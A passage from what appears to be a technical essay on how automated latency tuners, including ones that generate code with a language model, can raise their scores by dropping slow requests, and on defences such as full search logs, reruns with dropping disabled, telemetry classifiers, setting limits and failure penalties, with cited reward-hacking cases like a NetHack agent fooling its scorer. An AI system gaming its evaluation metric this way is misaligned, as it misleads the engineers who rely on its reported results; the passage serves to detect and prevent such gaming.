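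The prompt also affects what the model knows. According to *Let the Barbarians In*, GEPA gives the model the previous program along with traces and metrics from its evaluation. The model can learn about the loss from those traces if they list failed requests, but has to infer it from the code if they contain only a p99.

### What engineers can use instead

**A full search log.** SLO-Tuner needs to keep only its best result, but engineers should save the settings, raw latencies and request counts from every run. Each of the tuner's eight steps tests the current configuration and up to seven neighbors, so a search can have as many as 65 runs, including a final rerun. Neighboring configurations differ in one setting, so comparing them helps to show what that setting did. In the timeout example, the log would link both gains to lost requests.

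Engineers can also use the raw data to re-rank all the candidates under a different score without running the server. But they cannot learn from the log how long a dropped request would have taken, and any errors in its counts will remain.

**A rerun with dropping disabled.** SLO-Tuner reruns its best configuration at the end. SCOOT reruns its best configuration several times, with requests arriving in different orders, and reports the worst result. These reruns reduce the effect of luck, but they still leave out anything the original measurements left out.

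To test whether dropping requests caused the improvement, engineers can keep the winning settings but allow a very long timeout and turn off refusals. In the original 300-request example, where six requests take 2.0 seconds, the p99 would return to 2.0 seconds. If it stayed low, the improvement would have another cause.

This rerun can mislead during an overload. Turning off refusals may create a long queue and make a good load-shedding rule look bad, so engineers should repeat the comparison at a load the server can handle. The rerun is also harder with generated code, which may have no single switch that stops it from dropping requests.

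With only three settings, engineers can go further and test every combination of the old and new values. That takes eight runs, or less than six minutes at SLO-Tuner's 40 seconds per run, plus the time to restart the server.

**A classifier trained on telemetry.** *TUNA* (2025) describes a tuner for cloud applications that uses telemetry, the routine readings from a system's components, to correct for noise in its performance measurements. It also takes repeated samples and checks for outliers. Across six workloads and three systems, it reduced variability and improved the tuned systems' performance.

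Engineers could use similar readings to detect dropped requests. They would run configurations that drop a known share of requests, then train a classifier on the processor time, network traffic and number of tokens produced. The classifier would resemble a probe, but it would use measurements of the server instead of the tuner.

The signal may be weak. If every reply has 64 tokens, serving 300 requests produces 19,200 tokens. If the server drops six requests before starting them, it produces 18,816, only 2% fewer, and ordinary variation could hide the difference. The classifier could also learn to recognize unusual settings instead of dropped requests. The classifier is most useful for finding large losses in services where nobody has a reliable count from the clients.

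**Limits on settings.** Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller for a fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the reactor. The researchers removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and it still learned to control the plasma.

Engineers can similarly stop a tuner from changing the timeout, but other settings can cause timeouts too. The SCOOT paper reports that, for some services, vLLM often crashed with a timeout error when a setting that delays scheduling was high. Limits can also rule out useful changes, such as load shedding during an overload.

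**A charge for failures.** Suppose each failed request counts as a latency of 10 seconds, whatever the timeout. With SLO-Tuner's other rules unchanged, these are the scores for the original 300-request example, before hardware cost:

| How the score treats a failure | All six slow requests served | All six dropped after 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| Counts it as 1.5 seconds | 5.8 | 8.3 |
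| Counts it as 10 seconds | 5.8 | −34.2 |

In the last case, the p99 is 10 seconds and the penalty is 5 × (10 − 1.2) = 44, so the score is 9.8 − 44 = −34.2. As long as the latency assigned to failed requests exceeds every real latency, replacing a slow request with a failure cannot lower the p99.

However, the penalty does not always discourage dropping requests. If the server dropped only three of the six slow requests, three users would get no answer, but the p99 would still be 2.0 seconds and the score would still be 5.8. The mean would rise from 0.53 to 0.61 seconds, assuming the fast requests take 0.5 seconds on average. The score should therefore include the mean or a separate penalty for each failure, as well as the p99.

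SCOOT avoids giving crashed configurations a penalty score because a suitable value is hard to choose and can mislead the Gaussian process. The model may predict poor performance for good configurations near a crash, so the search neglects them. One solution is to predict the share of missing requests and the latency of served requests separately, then apply the penalty to those predictions, so that the ranking includes the penalty but the latency model doesn't have to fit it.

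### Repairing the score or detecting tampering

If the score counts every offered request and penalizes each failure enough, a tuner gains nothing by dropping requests that it could have served at an acceptable latency. On this view, detection is unnecessary. Fixing the score also avoids some of a detector's problems, such as false alarms and the work of collecting training examples. The history of GenProg supports this approach, since Lehman and colleagues report that changing its score or forbidding certain behavior eventually led to properly repaired programs.

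But someone had to notice each problem before fixing it, and one repair may not be enough. Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search first placed all the atoms at the same point. Physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

A score can also seem reliable until a stronger search tests it. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in the game NetHack. It learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters look like the Oracle, and the scoring code accepted them. The agent appeared to succeed 40% of the time. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole in the same environment. Dharna and colleagues advise researchers to keep distrusting new objectives even after extensive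 testing.

The best argument for detection is that engineers cannot penalize a tuner for exploiting a gap they have not thought of. For example, few people would have listed radio signals from nearby computers as a way to pass an oscillator test.

A detector may also miss kinds of tampering absent from its training data. For example, a classifier trained to catch dropped requests would probably not recognize a blank first token. In the oscillator experiment, people found the problem by examining the output with another instrument. Independent measurements and close inspection of surprising results therefore protect better against unknown gaps than a classifier trained on known ones.

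For a hill climber with a few settings, engineers should repair the score first. Such a tuner can lose requests in only a few ways, and counting requests can expose most of them. Engineers can then use their remaining effort to check the winning configuration with an independent replay. A tuner that writes code can create gaps that nobody anticipated, so engineers also need to keep inspecting it during the search.
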